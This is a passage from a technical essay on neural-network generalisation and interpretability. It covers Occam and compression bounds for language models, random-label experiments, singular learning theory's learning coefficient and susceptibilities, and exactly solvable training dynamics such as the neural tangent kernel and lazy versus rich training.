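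An exact description of this function has to include the 100,000 isolated points where it repeats a wrong note. If the mangoes are spread evenly over the possible measurements, listing those points takes about 4.9 million bits, or nearly five bits per training example. For a function with a description this long, the Occam bound allows a gap of 1.3, which is useless because the gap can't exceed 1. The real gap is 0.1. More data barely helps, because the number of exceptions grows in proportion to the number of examples.

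Good generalisation therefore doesn't guarantee an exact description shorter than the data. The true rule about mangoes is a short approximate description in this example, but only because mangoes happen to follow a simple rule. Bushnaq could fairly call the wrong notes a database and set them aside. The plain nearest-neighbour method is harder to divide this way, because the same million records are both the stored facts and the basis of every new prediction. Setting them aside would leave only the instruction to copy the nearest record.

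The weaker claim, that some description is shorter than the weights, is often true for a reason unrelated to generalisation. The toy network with 20 inputs has 704,000 bits of weights. Its 10,000 training examples take only 210,000 bits, at 21 bits each, and a short program could recover the weights by rerunning the training on them. This would also work if the answers were random and the network had learned nothing useful.

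### Networks trained on random labels

Real networks can do what the mango method does. In an influential experiment, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016, *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*) replaced the correct labels in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, with random ones. An image classifier with about 1.6 million weights still learned every training label. On test images it scored 9.8%, about what guessing would give. Trained on the true labels, with no other change, it scored 85.8%. Even on ImageNet, which has over a million images and 1,000 classes, a network learned 95% of the random labels.

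When Zhang and colleagues corrupted only some of the labels, the networks again fitted all of them, and test error rose steadily with the share of corrupted labels. These cases are the closest to the mangoes, because the same network both memorises noise and generalises.

The experiment ruled out explanations of generalisation that depend only on what a network can represent, because the network, and therefore any measure of its capacity, was the same in both cases. The Occam bound does distinguish the cases. A function that reproduces 50,000 random labels in ten classes takes at least about 166,000 bits to describe on average, which gives a bound of 1.07 on the gap between training and test error. Since that gap cannot exceed 1, the bound guarantees nothing, which is consistent with the network doing no better than chance on test data. For correct labels, the bound depends on how far the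 trained network can be compressed. Wilson cites a bound that puts the test error of a CIFAR-10 network with millions of weights at no more than 16.6%, with 95% confidence.

Wilson also notes that the behaviour is not unique to neural networks. A Gaussian process, which is a kernel method, reproduces the results with partly corrupted labels.

### A built-in preference for simple functions

If a network can memorise anything, it's not obvious why training on real data so often finds a function that works on new inputs. One answer is that simple functions take up far more of the space of possible weights than complicated ones, so training is likely to reach them first.

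In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) tested this on functions of seven yes-or-no inputs. The inputs have 128 possible combinations, so there are 2¹²⁸ possible functions, about 3 × 10³⁸. They set the weights of a ten-layer network at random 100 million times and recorded which function each setting produced. They measured each function's complexity by how far a standard compression method could shrink its table of 128 answers.

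The probability of getting a particular function fell roughly exponentially as its complexity rose. The number of functions rises exponentially with complexity, and the two effects nearly cancelled, so the network was about as likely to produce a simple function as a complex one. A function picked uniformly at random from the whole list would almost certainly be complex.

This network is useful because its preference for simple functions can be weakened. When Mingard and colleagues drew the starting weights from a distribution eight times as wide, the simplest functions were still about 10²⁵ times as probable as the average function, but this was no longer enough to offset the much greater number of complex ones. They trained both versions on 64 of the inputs and tested them on the other 64. The version with the weaker preference did much worse when the target function was simple, and both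 did badly when it was very complex.

This is better evidence than a correlation between simplicity and success, because the researchers changed the preference for simplicity and watched generalisation change with it. It also shows why the preference isn't enough by itself, since it helps only if the world is simple in the same sense and gives no advantage when averaged over all possible targets. Seven-bit functions are also very different from language, and a table that compresses well in one particular order need not correspond to a rule a person would recognise.

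The preference explains what is wrong with Bushnaq's polynomial. Wilson fits polynomials with a penalty Σγʲwⱼ², where wⱼ is the coefficient of the j-th power and γ is greater than 1, so the penalty is heavier on higher powers. If the data lie on a straight line, many settings of the coefficients fit perfectly, but the line has the smallest penalty. In tests on three kinds of curve, a 15th-order polynomial with this sort of penalty did at least as well as a 2nd-order one and an unpenalised 15th-order one at every sample size. Size alone doesn't make a polynomial a lookup table, though a huge one would generalise badly if nothing in the fitting favoured low powers.

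### How far language models compress

We can partly measure whether large networks have short descriptions by compressing them and putting the results into the bound. *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (2023) did this first for language models, treating each document as one training example. Because there are far fewer documents than weights, the method needed extreme compression, and the compressed models produced ungrammatical text.

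Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues (2024), in *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models*, proved a version of the bound that counts tokens. They applied it to LLaMA 2, a family of models from Meta, after rounding each weight to about 2 bits. The smallest model has 7 billion weights, so it then takes up roughly 14 billion bits. This is small compared with the dataset's 1.2 trillion tokens, so the square-root term in the bound is only about 0.06. The bound guarantees that the model's top choice for the next token is wrong at most 47.5% of the time, compared with 99.99% for guessing. The guarantee covers passages from the dataset with the next token drawn afresh, but not new passages.

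Their method also gives bounds for the n-gram descriptions discussed earlier. With four preceding tokens as context, a table of n-gram counts has a bound of 22.4 bits per token, which is worse than the 15.6 for random guessing because the table is so long. A small GPT-2 model restricted to the same four tokens has a bound of 7.9.

An experiment by Lotfi and colleagues is relevant to Bushnaq's database. They trained some models on number sequences generated by short formulas and others on random sequences of the same numbers, then stored the weights with less and less precision. The models lost the random sequences far sooner than the patterned ones. So memorised data and learned rules respond differently to compression, which is encouraging for anyone who wants to separate them. But each model had learned only one kind of sequence, so the experiment did not separate facts from rules inside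 a single network.

The guarantee for LLaMA 2 with 70 billion weights is weaker, at 58.3%, because rounding uses bits for every weight, even one that holds no information. In *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale*, Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025) looked for a measure of what the weights contain. They studied models trained on about 20 tokens per weight, roughly the best ratio for a fixed amount of computation. But language models typically have hundreds of times more weights than training documents. Bushnaq's premise that a network has more weights than data points can therefore be true or false of the same model, depending on whether tokens or documents count as data points.

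Finzi and colleagues use the loss during training to estimate how much information a model has absorbed. A model that is still learning needs more bits to encode each new token than the finished model would, and the sum of these extra bits is an approximate upper limit on that information. In the Pythia models this total grew roughly as the square root of the number of weights, so larger models held less information per weight. Finzi and colleagues acknowledge that this does not explain why the information is so low. The low total follows from the shape of the loss curve, which is itself unexplained.

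*Requential Coding* (Qiu, Finzi and colleagues, 2026) turned the idea into a code that can reconstruct a model. A "student" network generates candidate passages of text using a random-number generator whose starting value both sender and receiver know. A better-trained "teacher" network picks one, and the student trains on it. The sender transmits only the number of the chosen candidate. The receiver has an identical student, so it can regenerate the passage and train on it too. Sending each choice takes about as many bits as the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the teacher's predictions and the student's, so the sender transmits almost nothing when the two agree.

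The resulting code took about 1 bit per weight for models with 20 tokens per weight, and less for larger models. Among models with equal loss, the larger ones needed fewer bits in total, despite having up to a hundred times as many weights. The code also gave tighter guarantees than a hypothetical method that rounds weights to 4 bits without losing accuracy. It describes the student, not the teacher, so for an ordinary model it describes a close imitation. Even so, Bushnaq seems to be right that these models have descriptions much shorter than their weights, though the evidence comes from measurement, not from the fact that they generalise.

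### Structure that a limited observer can use

Kolmogorov complexity doesn't depend on how long the shortest program takes to run, which matters for Segerie's chess example. Perfect play in every endgame has a short description, because a few pages of code could hold the rules of chess and an instruction to work backwards from every possible checkmate. But no player could carry out that procedure at the board, and someone with two minutes on the clock needs memorised patterns instead.

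Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, build a limit on computing into the definition. Consider programs P that assign probabilities to some data X and run within a time limit T. Choose the one that minimises

|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)],

where |P| is the program's length in bits. This is the familiar sum of model and exceptions, with a deadline added. The length of the winning program is the epiplexity of the data, a measure of the structure that an observer with that much computing time can use. The remaining term, the time-bounded entropy, is what looks random to such an observer.

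A pseudorandom number generator is a short program that stretches a short secret seed into a long string of digits, so the string has a short description and therefore low Kolmogorov complexity. But without the seed, nobody could find that description in reasonable time. Finzi and colleagues prove that for any observer whose running time grows only as a fixed power of the string's length, the string is almost all entropy and has practically no epiplexity.

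The Game of Life, in which cells on a grid switch on and off by a few fixed rules, illustrates the opposite. An observer with enough time can apply the rules, but one with less time does better to learn about the shapes that emerge, such as the "gliders" that travel across the grid, and how they behave when they meet. The best description for an observer with little time can therefore be longer than the rules that produced the data. AlphaZero seems to be a similar case. It learned from the rules of its games and a simple training procedure, without human games to copy, yet the result is a large network that plays better than any person. By Kolmogorov's measure, the network contains hardly any information beyond the rules and the training procedure, but for a player who can't rerun the training it contains a great deal.

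Qiu and colleagues used their code to compare how much structure networks extracted from different kinds of data, with 5 billion tokens of each. The networks extracted almost none from random strings or endlessly repeating strings, a substantial amount from images, and the most from text. The same measurements show that language models can be compressed to far less than the size of their weights, but they also suggest that text contains an unusually large amount to learn, which makes a brief account of these models less likely.

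### Short and still unreadable

None of these results depends on whether a person could follow the description. The bound is tighter when the description is short compared with the training data, and almost any description is short compared with 1.2 trillion tokens. The compressed LLaMA 2 model takes up 14 billion bits, which would fill about 1,750 books of a million characters each with rounded weights. A requential code is shorter, but it is a list of which candidate passages the teacher picked, and the only known way to use it is to repeat the training. Epiplexity allows for an observer's limits, but the observer is a computer program with a time limit, which doesn't need familiar concepts or a small number of parts.

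Segerie made this objection in 2023. He was willing to grant much of the case for a short description, but he saw no argument that people could understand it. Bushnaq's next reply instead addressed doubts that anyone could write a comparable AI from scratch. But Bushnaq had already called it a "leap of faith" that the description would look like an algorithm with steps one could run. Earlier in the debate he had compared such algorithms to the fast Fourier transform, a quick way of splitting a signal into frequencies, which had to be discovered but which engineers now learn routinely. He had also proposed a demanding test of success, that a person who understood a language model could write a Python program that did a decent job of the same task without training. A requential code fails this test however short it is, because decoding it only gives back another network.

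## Counting effective parameters with singular learning theory

Code lengths measured after training show that large language models hold far less information than their weights could store, but not why. Singular learning theory, which Bushnaq cited to support his argument, offers a geometric explanation. The statistician Sumio Watanabe has developed the theory over more than two decades. Its central quantity, the learning coefficient, measures a solution's effective number of parameters, which can be much smaller than the number of weights.

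### Why counting weights fails

Statisticians often choose between models with the Bayesian information criterion (BIC). In one common form, it gives a model with d parameters, fitted to n examples, the score

n·L + (d/2) ln n,

where L is the average loss on those examples and a lower score is better. The second term is a penalty for size. It comes from asking what share of all possible weights fits the data well. If the loss rises like a bowl around the best weights, n examples locate each weight to within about 1/√n. The share is then roughly (1/√n)ᵈ, and minus its logarithm is (d/2) ln n.

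For the toy network with 22,001 weights and 10,000 training examples, the penalty is about 101,000 nats. Guessing every answer by coin toss requires no parameters and has a total loss of 10,000 × ln 2, or about 6,900 nats. It therefore scores far better than the network, even if the network answers every possible input correctly.

The mistake is treating the loss as a bowl that rises in every direction from its lowest point. If someone doubles all the weights going into one of the toy network's middle units and halves the weight coming out, every output stays the same. This gives at least 1,000 directions, one for each unit, in which the loss doesn't rise. If a unit's outgoing weight is zero, its 21 incoming weights have no effect on the output. Statisticians call models with this kind of redundancy singular. *Deep Learning is Singular, and That's Good* (2020) attributes both the failure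 of the bowl approximation and the surprising ability of large networks to generalise to this redundancy.

### The volume of good solutions

Watanabe's replacement for the penalty is λ ln n, where λ is the learning coefficient. To define it, let V(ε) be the volume of weights whose loss, averaged over the data-generating process, is within ε of the minimum. As ε approaches zero,

V(ε) ≈ c · ε^λ · (ln 1/ε)^(m−1),

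where c is a constant and m is a whole number called the multiplicity. Watanabe proved that singular models obey this law under some technical conditions. A small λ means that the volume shrinks slowly, so good weights remain plentiful even when the tolerance is strict. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, give an equivalent reading in bits: halving an already small tolerance makes the good weights cost about λ more bits to specify.

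Suppose a model has two weights, each between −1 and 1, and its loss is w₁² + w₂². For small ε, the weights with loss at most ε fill a disc of radius √ε, whose area is πε. The exponent of ε is 1, so λ = 1, which is the full count d/2 for d = 2.

The second loss is (w₁w₂)². It arises, up to a constant factor, in the tiny network f(x) = w₁·w₂·x when the right answer is always zero. Either weight can take any value as long as the other is zero, so the perfect solutions form a cross. The good weights are those for which w₁w₂ lies between −√ε and √ε, and integrating gives their area as

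4√ε · (1 + ½ ln 1/ε).

Here λ = 1/2 and m = 2. The table gives the good weights as a share of the whole square.

| Allowed excess loss ε | w₁² + w₂² | (w₁w₂)² |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.79% | 33% |
| 0.0001 | 0.0079% | 5.6% |
| 0.000001 | 0.000079% | 0.79% |

The cross covers as much area at a tolerance of one millionth as the disc does at one hundredth. Curvature alone would give the wrong number of effective parameters at the centre of the cross. All the second derivatives are zero there, which suggests a count of zero, but λ is 1/2.

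With n examples, there is too little data to detect an excess loss much smaller than 1/n. The share of weights with an excess loss below 1/n is V(1/n), which is roughly n to the power −λ. The new penalty is minus the logarithm of this share, or about λ ln n. λ also determines how well a Bayesian learner generalises. Such a learner spreads probability over all the possible weights instead of settling on one list, and *Math for AI safety* (2026), a survey for mathematicians, gives its expected excess loss on new data as about λ/n.

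Finding λ exactly is hard. Even for networks with a single middle layer, like the toy network, researchers often have only upper bounds. *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (2026) derives new bounds because an earlier formula can give values far from the known ones.

### Bayesian learning and gradient descent

With the new penalty, a solution's score is n·L + λ ln n plus smaller terms, and the loss term grows faster than the penalty as data accumulate. Suppose solution A has a loss 0.01 nats per example higher than solution B, but a λ that is 100 lower. A has the better score until 0.01n exceeds 100 ln n, at about 117,000 examples. Around that point, a Bayesian learner would shift nearly all its probability from A to B. The theory therefore predicts that learning can proceed in sudden steps, each to a more accurate and more complex solution.

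*Math for AI safety* states that singular learning theory is exact for Bayesian learning but doesn't apply directly to gradient descent, which developers use to train networks. *Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials* (2026) also points out that the theory describes what happens as the sample grows, whereas gradient descent searches for low points of the loss on one fixed sample.

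Proponents accept much of this. *You Are What You Eat* (2025) grants that gradient descent need not find the weights a Bayesian would consider most probable, but argues that the theory has been a useful guide in experiments. *Almost Bayesian* (2025) tries to narrow the gap by relating the long-run behaviour of gradient descent to a modified form of Bayesian learning. For now, the theorems don't carry over to trained networks, so the case for applying λ to these networks rests on experiments.

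### Estimating λ near a trained solution

The experiments use the local learning coefficient, for which V(ε) counts only weights near the trained solution w*. Nobody can measure a volume in millions of dimensions directly, so Lau and colleagues estimate λ by sampling. They draw nearby weights w with probability proportional to

exp(−nβL(w) − (γ/2)‖w − w*‖²).

The first term makes weights with a low loss more likely, and the second keeps the samples close to w*. The settings β and γ control the strength of each. To draw the samples, a program repeatedly takes a small gradient step and adds random noise. The estimate is then

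nβ × (average loss of the samples − loss at w*).

This works because, if we ignore the pull towards w*, the average rise in loss along a bowl-shaped direction is 1/(2nβ) however steep the bowl is, since samples spread further in shallower bowls. Multiplying by nβ gives 1/2 for each such direction. A direction in which the loss rises as the fourth power of distance gives 1/4, and a flat direction gives 0.

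Lau and colleagues checked the method on deep linear networks, which leave out the step that sets negative results to zero. These are among the few networks whose true λ is known, and the estimates were accurate for networks of up to 100 million parameters. When they trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10, larger learning rates, smaller batches and more momentum were each associated with lower estimates of λ and higher test accuracy, even though the training loss reached zero in most runs. Nobody knows the classifier's true λ, so these estimates are only useful for comparing runs.

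The estimates also change in informative ways during training. In *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024) tracked λ in a language model with about 3 million parameters. They used the plateaus in the curve to divide training into five stages and looked for what changed in each. The model learned which pairs of tokens are common in the first stage and longer n-grams in the second, which is close to the order that Belrose and colleagues found. During the third and fourth stages, it formed an induction circuit, a group of attention heads that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicts whatever followed it. Attention heads are parts of a transformer that bring in information from earlier positions.

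Training from other random starting points produced similar stages. In a second transformer, with about 50,000 parameters, λ showed clear boundaries between stages, while statistics based on second derivatives did not. This is good evidence that changes in λ often coincide with changes in what a network has learned. But Hoogland and colleagues could learn only the timing of these changes from the λ curve, and they needed other measurements to find out what the network was learning at each stage.

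### Compression and the size of the estimates

The learning coefficient λ also measures a description length. In *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025) consider two-part codes, which describe data by a model plus its exceptions. They prove that some such code exceeds the best possible length by only λ log n, up to smaller terms, assuming that the n examples are independent and that the network can represent the data-generating process exactly. The code gives shorter strings to functions that occupy more of the weight space, meaning that more settings of the weights compute them.

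They tested the connection on Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters. At many points in training, they rounded the weights to a limited number of evenly spaced values and found the fewest values that kept the loss from rising by more than 0.5. This number increased with the estimated λ, and the relationship was close to linear over selected ranges of training (R² of at least 0.98). A different way of compressing the weight matrices gave a looser relationship, which levelled off for the largest model late in training.

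λ and compressibility both rise during training, and Urdshals and colleagues note that plotting the critical number of values against training steps gives similar curves. The R² of 0.98 is therefore not decisive, because the fit would look good even if the two had nothing else in common. Comparing models trained equally long but with different values of λ would be a stronger test.

A bigger problem is that the estimates are only in the hundreds, for models with millions to billions of weights. If λ were 500, λ log₂ n would be about 20,000 bits even for a trillion examples, or about 2,500 characters of text. Nobody believes that a large language model has learned so little, and the requential codes described earlier use up to one bit per weight. The formula omits terms that may be large at any realistic n. But Urdshals and colleagues themselves call the values unrealistic and acknowledge that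 the estimates depend on β, when in principle they should not. They did not get stable results with the one value of β that theory recommends.

They respond by comparing a single model with itself during training, using the same sampler settings throughout, in the hope that any bias stays constant. They also present the compression results as an independent check on the estimates. This is a reasonable defence of λ as a relative measure, but it doesn't support reading an estimate as the actual number of effective parameters.

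### Two programs for the same function

The learning coefficient λ is related to program length, but it also depends on how a program works. *Geometry of Program Synthesis* (2021) shows that a program's Kolmogorov complexity sets an upper bound on its λ. In *Programs as Singularities*, Murfet and Troiani (2025) study how λ depends on a program's workings using Turing machines, simple model computers that follow a table of instructions while reading and writing symbols on a tape.

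A table of instructions is discrete, so it has no nearby weights to sample. Murfet and Troiani create some by giving the computer a small probability of misreading each entry. These error probabilities act as the weights. The loss reflects how often misreading leads to a wrong answer, so an entry matters if misreading it changes the output.

Their main example is a machine that checks whether a string of As and Bs contains an A. Its table has six rows, and there are 30 ways to get a single entry wrong. They ran the machine for two steps on the six possible strings of one or two letters. For 24 of these errors, a single misreading never changed the answer. The effects of the other six overlapped, so the loss curves upwards to second order in only four independent directions, whereas BIC would count 30.

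A second machine performs the same task with different instructions. In general, two programs that compute the same function can have different learning coefficients λ, so a Bayesian learner can favour one even though their predictions are identical. The learning coefficient therefore depends on the algorithm as well as the function. A surrogate model that matches every output could have a very different λ.

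Error correction is one feature that lowers λ. If only certain entries can be misread, and the program still gives the right answers after any C misreadings, λ is at most d/(2(C+1)), where d is now the number of possible errors. For the 24 harmless errors, with C = 1, this limit is 6, half the usual 12. Simplicity in this sense depends as much on tolerance of errors as on brevity, and built-in safeguards could make a program longer.

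Murfet and Troiani note that the geometry depends on which universal machine runs the program. For example, a machine that recognised part of the program and looked up its result in a table would completely hide that part's structure. They describe λ as a starting point and "not the complete story", and they offer the extension to neural networks as a hypothesis.

### From one number to many

λ is a single number, and two networks with nothing else in common could share the same value. However well we estimate it, we can't tell from it whether a network plays chess or translates French. Proponents have responded by measuring how the geometry around each part of a network depends on the data.

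Baker, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Structural Inference*, call their version a susceptibility. It is the rate at which a part's contribution to the loss changes when the training data shift slightly, for example towards computer code. Nobody has to retrain the network to find it. For each sample of nearby weights w, the researchers calculate φ(w), the rise in overall loss when only one attention head's weights change, and ΔL(w), the loss on the new data minus the loss on the old. The susceptibility is

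χ = −Cov(φ, ΔL),

the negative of the covariance between the two. The new data can be as small as one token in one context. After subtracting each head's average, a negative value suggests that the head helps to predict that token, and a positive value suggests that it works against the prediction.

They applied this to a 3-million-parameter transformer with 16 attention heads and looked for the main patterns in the results. The strongest pattern, which followed the boundaries between words, was nearly the same for every head and accounted for 95% of the variation in the first layer and 99% in the second. The next pattern accounted for only 1.8% and 0.4%, but it separated the five heads of the induction circuit from the other eleven. The same split appeared in all four training runs. Earlier work on the same model had already identified the circuit, so this was a test against a known answer,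 which the method passed.

*Towards Spectroscopy* (2026) uses the method on a larger scale, computing 780,000 sets of susceptibilities for a 14-million-parameter Pythia model. It finds hundreds of clusters, which match patterns such as sentence openings, mathematical notation and code-like syntax. Each cluster is a collection of tokens in context, and someone still has to interpret it. *Patterning* (2026) reverses the procedure and uses susceptibilities to choose training data that will produce a desired internal structure. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) applies susceptibilities to removing biases from reward models, the networks that score answers during training, including one with 9 billion parameters.

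All these measurements rely on the same kind of sampler, and Ji, Wang and Sun (November 2026) raise doubts about it in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*. In a Pythia model with 1 billion parameters, they found that the standard sampler moved each weight by several times its own size and changed the model's predictions. The samples were therefore no longer near the trained solution in any useful sense. When the researchers restrained the samples enough to preserve the predictions, the estimate reflected almost nothing except the restraint.

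Ji and colleagues instead explicitly confined the samples to a region where the predictions hold, and compared the geometry with a mechanism they had identified separately. They first used interventions to find a five-stage circuit for closing nested brackets correctly, then examined all 144 of the model's attention heads and feed-forward blocks at 154 points in training. When a part's average curvature changed, the effect of removing that part tended to change too, with a median rank correlation of 0.51.

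Much of that correlation came from a trend shared across the whole model, and average curvature is a standard measure that doesn't require singular learning theory. A count of constrained directions, which is closer to λ, was more specific to individual parts. It tracked changes in their importance across the model as a whole, but did not reflect the continued growth of circuit parts that had already formed. Ji and colleagues think the geometry could automatically signal when and where a mechanism forms. Researchers would still need interventions to work out what the mechanism computes.

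## What theories of training can predict without reading the network

Ji and colleagues had to intervene on a particular model to find out what its mechanism computed. Other theorists hope to predict some quantities from the training set-up alone, such as a network's final error or the order in which it learns the parts of a task. In April 2026 Simon and colleagues grouped this work under the name learning mechanics. They want a mathematical theory of how weights change during training, with numerical predictions that experiments can refute. Most of these predictions would be about averages over many weights or examples. They don't want the theory to describe everything in a network, because a description that complete would be as large as the network and of little use.

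Some of their best evidence comes from simplified networks whose training theorists can solve exactly.

### Strong components first

A deep linear network only multiplies and adds, so a single layer could compute the same function. Its training is still complicated because the gradient for each layer depends on the weights in the others.

Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, solved the case with one middle layer. They assumed that the inputs are uncorrelated with each other and vary equally. A table of correlations between inputs and outputs then contains everything such a network can learn from the data. The singular value decomposition splits this table into components, each linking one pattern of inputs to one pattern of outputs. In data about animals, one component might link feathers and a beak to flying and laying eggs. Each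 component has a strength s.

Let a be the network's current value for a component, which should end up at s. It is the product of a weight leading into the middle layer and a weight leading out of it. If the two weights are equal, gradient descent in very small steps gives

τ · da/dt = 2a(s − a),

where τ is a time scale that gets shorter as the learning rate rises. Growth is slow at first because the gradient for each weight is proportional to the other weight, and both are tiny. It slows again near the end because little error remains. Starting from a small value a₀, the solution is

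a(t) = s·e^(2st/τ) / (e^(2st/τ) − 1 + s/a₀).

The network has half learned a component of strength s at time t = (τ/2s)·ln(s/a₀ − 1). With a₀ = 0.001, this is about 1.3τ for s = 3 and 3.5τ for s = 1.

| Time | Strength 3: share learned | Strength 1: share learned |
|---|---|---|
| 1τ | 12% | 0.7% |
| 2τ | 98% | 5% |
| 3.5τ | over 99.9% | 52% |
| 5τ | over 99.9% | 96% |

At 2τ the network has almost finished learning the first component and has barely started on the second. This order depends on the middle layer. Without that layer, the equation would be τ · da/dt = s − a, and the network would have learned half of every component by about 0.7τ, whatever the component's strength.

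The exact solution requires special starting weights that keep the components from interfering with each other. Saxe and colleagues also trained networks from small random weights, on 32 items whose 1,000 features came from a family tree. The formula approximated the learning curves reasonably well, even for a network with a nonlinear middle layer, though they warned that this probably depends on the task. The image classifiers that Belrose and colleagues studied learned in a broadly similar order, picking up averages and correlations before more complex structure.

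For a deep linear network, the theory completely describes the learned function at every moment of training, without anyone looking at the weights. If the middle layer has only ten units, for example, the final function consists of the ten strongest components. However, the theory doesn't determine which middle units carry which component, because rotating the whole middle layer gives an equally good solution. Each component is also a pair of lists of numbers, which may not match a concept like "bird".

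### A formula that names no features

The other solvable case keeps the nonlinear steps but assumes that the weights barely move from their random starting values θ₀. The function is then approximately

f(x; θ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + ∇f(x; θ₀)·(θ − θ₀),

where ∇f gives how steeply the output changes with each weight. For each input, ∇f(x; θ₀) is a fixed list of numbers, and training only decides how much each number counts. Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018), in *Neural Tangent Kernel*, proved that for a standard way of scaling the random weights, training follows this simpler form exactly as the layers become infinitely wide. The kernel in their title is

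K(x, x′) = ∇f(x; θ₀)·∇f(x′; θ₀).

It measures the similarity of two inputs. K is large if changing the weights to raise the output for x also raises it a lot for x′. If training on squared error continues until the network fits all n examples, the learned function is

f(x) = f(x; θ₀) + c₁K(x, x₁) + … + cₙK(x, xₙ).

The coefficients c are the solution of n linear equations, which require the formula to give the right answer on every training example.

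Suppose two training examples have right answers 1 and 0. Each has similarity 1 to itself, and their similarity to each other is 0.5. If the untrained network outputs 0 everywhere, the coefficients are 4/3 and −2/3. A new input with similarity 0.8 to the first example and 0.6 to the second gets the output 0.8 × 4/3 − 0.6 × 2/3, or about 0.67.

A network trained in this regime also learns some patterns before others. Jacot and colleagues calculated these patterns for a very wide network and 512 images of handwritten digits. The pattern learned fastest is nearly constant across all the images, so the network corrects its average output first. The next pattern takes about 42 times as long to learn. These patterns depend on the architecture and the images but not on the correct answers, whereas the components of a deep linear network depend on both the inputs and the answers.

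As a description, the formula is exact but long. For the toy network with 20 inputs, it would have 10,000 coefficients and use all 10,000 training examples for each prediction. The nearest-neighbour method for mangoes had the same problem, because its only rule was its stored records. The formula is useful for tracing a prediction back to the training examples behind it, and Simon and colleagues count methods based on this idea among the practical results of theory. But it has no terms for edges, words or anything else the network might have learned to detect.

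### Lazy and rich training

Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018), in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, called this regime, in which the weights hardly move, lazy training. They showed that almost any model can enter it, even without great width, if its output starts at zero and is multiplied by a large number α. The weights then need to move only about 1/α as far to fit the data, and over such a short distance the model behaves like its linear approximation.

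They also found that lazy training works badly for ordinary image classifiers. On CIFAR-10, two widened networks scored 61.7% and 56.7% on test images when forced into the lazy regime, compared with 89.7% and 91.0% when trained normally. Part of the gap arises because the lazy networks struggled to fit even the training images, classifying only 61.0% and 55.0% of them correctly. These figures probably understate what the regime can do, since a specially designed lazy network had reached 77.4% in earlier work, though that is still well below the results of normal training.

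In rich training, the weights move substantially and the internal representations adapt to the data. Simon and colleagues repeated a small experiment by Chizat and colleagues, in which a "student" network learns to match a "teacher" network. The teacher had three middle units, each sensitive to one direction in a two-dimensional input space, and the student had 200. With α = 0.1, the student's weights grew and clustered around the teacher's three directions. With α = 30, the weights hardly moved, although the loss still fell.

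In the first case, a plot of the weights shows the three directions that generated the data. In the second, the same plot shows little more than the random starting weights, even though the network has learned from the same examples. So a low loss doesn't guarantee that individual units represent anything. But the experiment is very small, and the researchers knew the three directions in advance.

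At first, theorists associated infinite width with lazy training, because their usual scaling divided the output by the square root of the width. Dividing by the width itself makes the weights move further and keeps training rich. Theorists first worked this out for networks with one middle layer and later extended the analysis to deeper ones. Their equations describe the units in a layer as a population, much as a physicist describes a gas without tracking each molecule. Lillicrap and Kording doubted that such a summary could work for networks, because units, unlike gas molecules, aren't interchangeable. The theory partly meets this objection, since groups of units within the population can specialise in different features, but it still doesn't describe what a particular unit in a particular network does.

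Simon and colleagues cite recent evidence that language models stay close to lazy training during fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a model to a new task. But they regard rich training as essential for most tasks, and no general formula for it exists. Theorists have solved special cases, such as networks with particular nonlinear steps, or targets that depend on only a few directions in the data. They also haven't proved that real networks are close enough to infinite ones for the limits to apply. Simon and colleagues call this assumption the Discretization Hypothesis and say that nobody has yet stated it precisely.

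The study of these limits has produced a widely known tool called maximal update parameterization, or µP, for choosing hyperparameters, the settings that engineers fix before training, such as the learning rate. The best values for a small network often fail on a large one. µP specifies how each setting should change with width so that training stays rich. Engineers can then tune a small model, which takes less compute, and use nearly the same settings for a large one. In a 2026 interview with Imbue, an AI company that supported the learning mechanics paper, Jamie Simon compared this to testing a model bridge before building the real one, which works only if the builder knows which properties change with size.

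### Laws for averages

Theorists can also start from regularities in real networks and try to explain them. The best known are neural scaling laws, in which test loss falls as a power of the amount of data, the number of weights or the amount of computation. If the exponent for data is 0.1, for example, ten times as much data multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.1), a reduction of about 21%. Simon and colleagues say that no existing theory reliably predicts these exponents across realistic settings.

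However, Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026) made some progress in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*. They predict the exponent for data from two measurements of the text: how quickly the correlation between two tokens fades as they get further apart, and how quickly uncertainty about the next token falls as more of the preceding text is included. Their formula has no adjustable numbers, and it closely matched the results of training GPT-2-style and LLaMA-style models from scratch on simple children's stories and on Wikipedia text.

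A rough argument shows why two such measurements could be enough. Suppose correlations at distance n fade as n^(−β). Estimates from D tokens have random errors of about 1/√D, so correlations are detectable only up to a distance of about D^(1/(2β)). If the avoidable uncertainty falls as n^(−γ) with context length n, a model that can use only that much context has an avoidable loss of about D^(−γ/(2β)). We can therefore calculate the exponent, γ/(2β), without looking inside a network.

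A scaling law predicts a network's average loss but not which inputs it gets wrong. For the taxi network trained on shortest routes, even a perfect prediction of average error would not have shown that the network failed after forced detours.

Another regularity concerns the weights themselves. The neural feature ansatz (an ansatz is an educated guess at the form of an answer) relates the first layer's weights, W₁, to the sensitivity of the trained network's output to its inputs:

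W₁ᵀW₁ ∝ Gᵅ, where G is the average of (∇ₓf)(∇ₓf)ᵀ over the data.

Here ∇ₓf measures how steeply the output changes with each input, and α is a positive power, often 1/2. The left side measures how strongly the first layer responds to each input direction, and the right side depends on how much each direction affects the output. If only two of the toy network's 20 inputs affected its output, the ansatz would predict weights of zero on the other 18.

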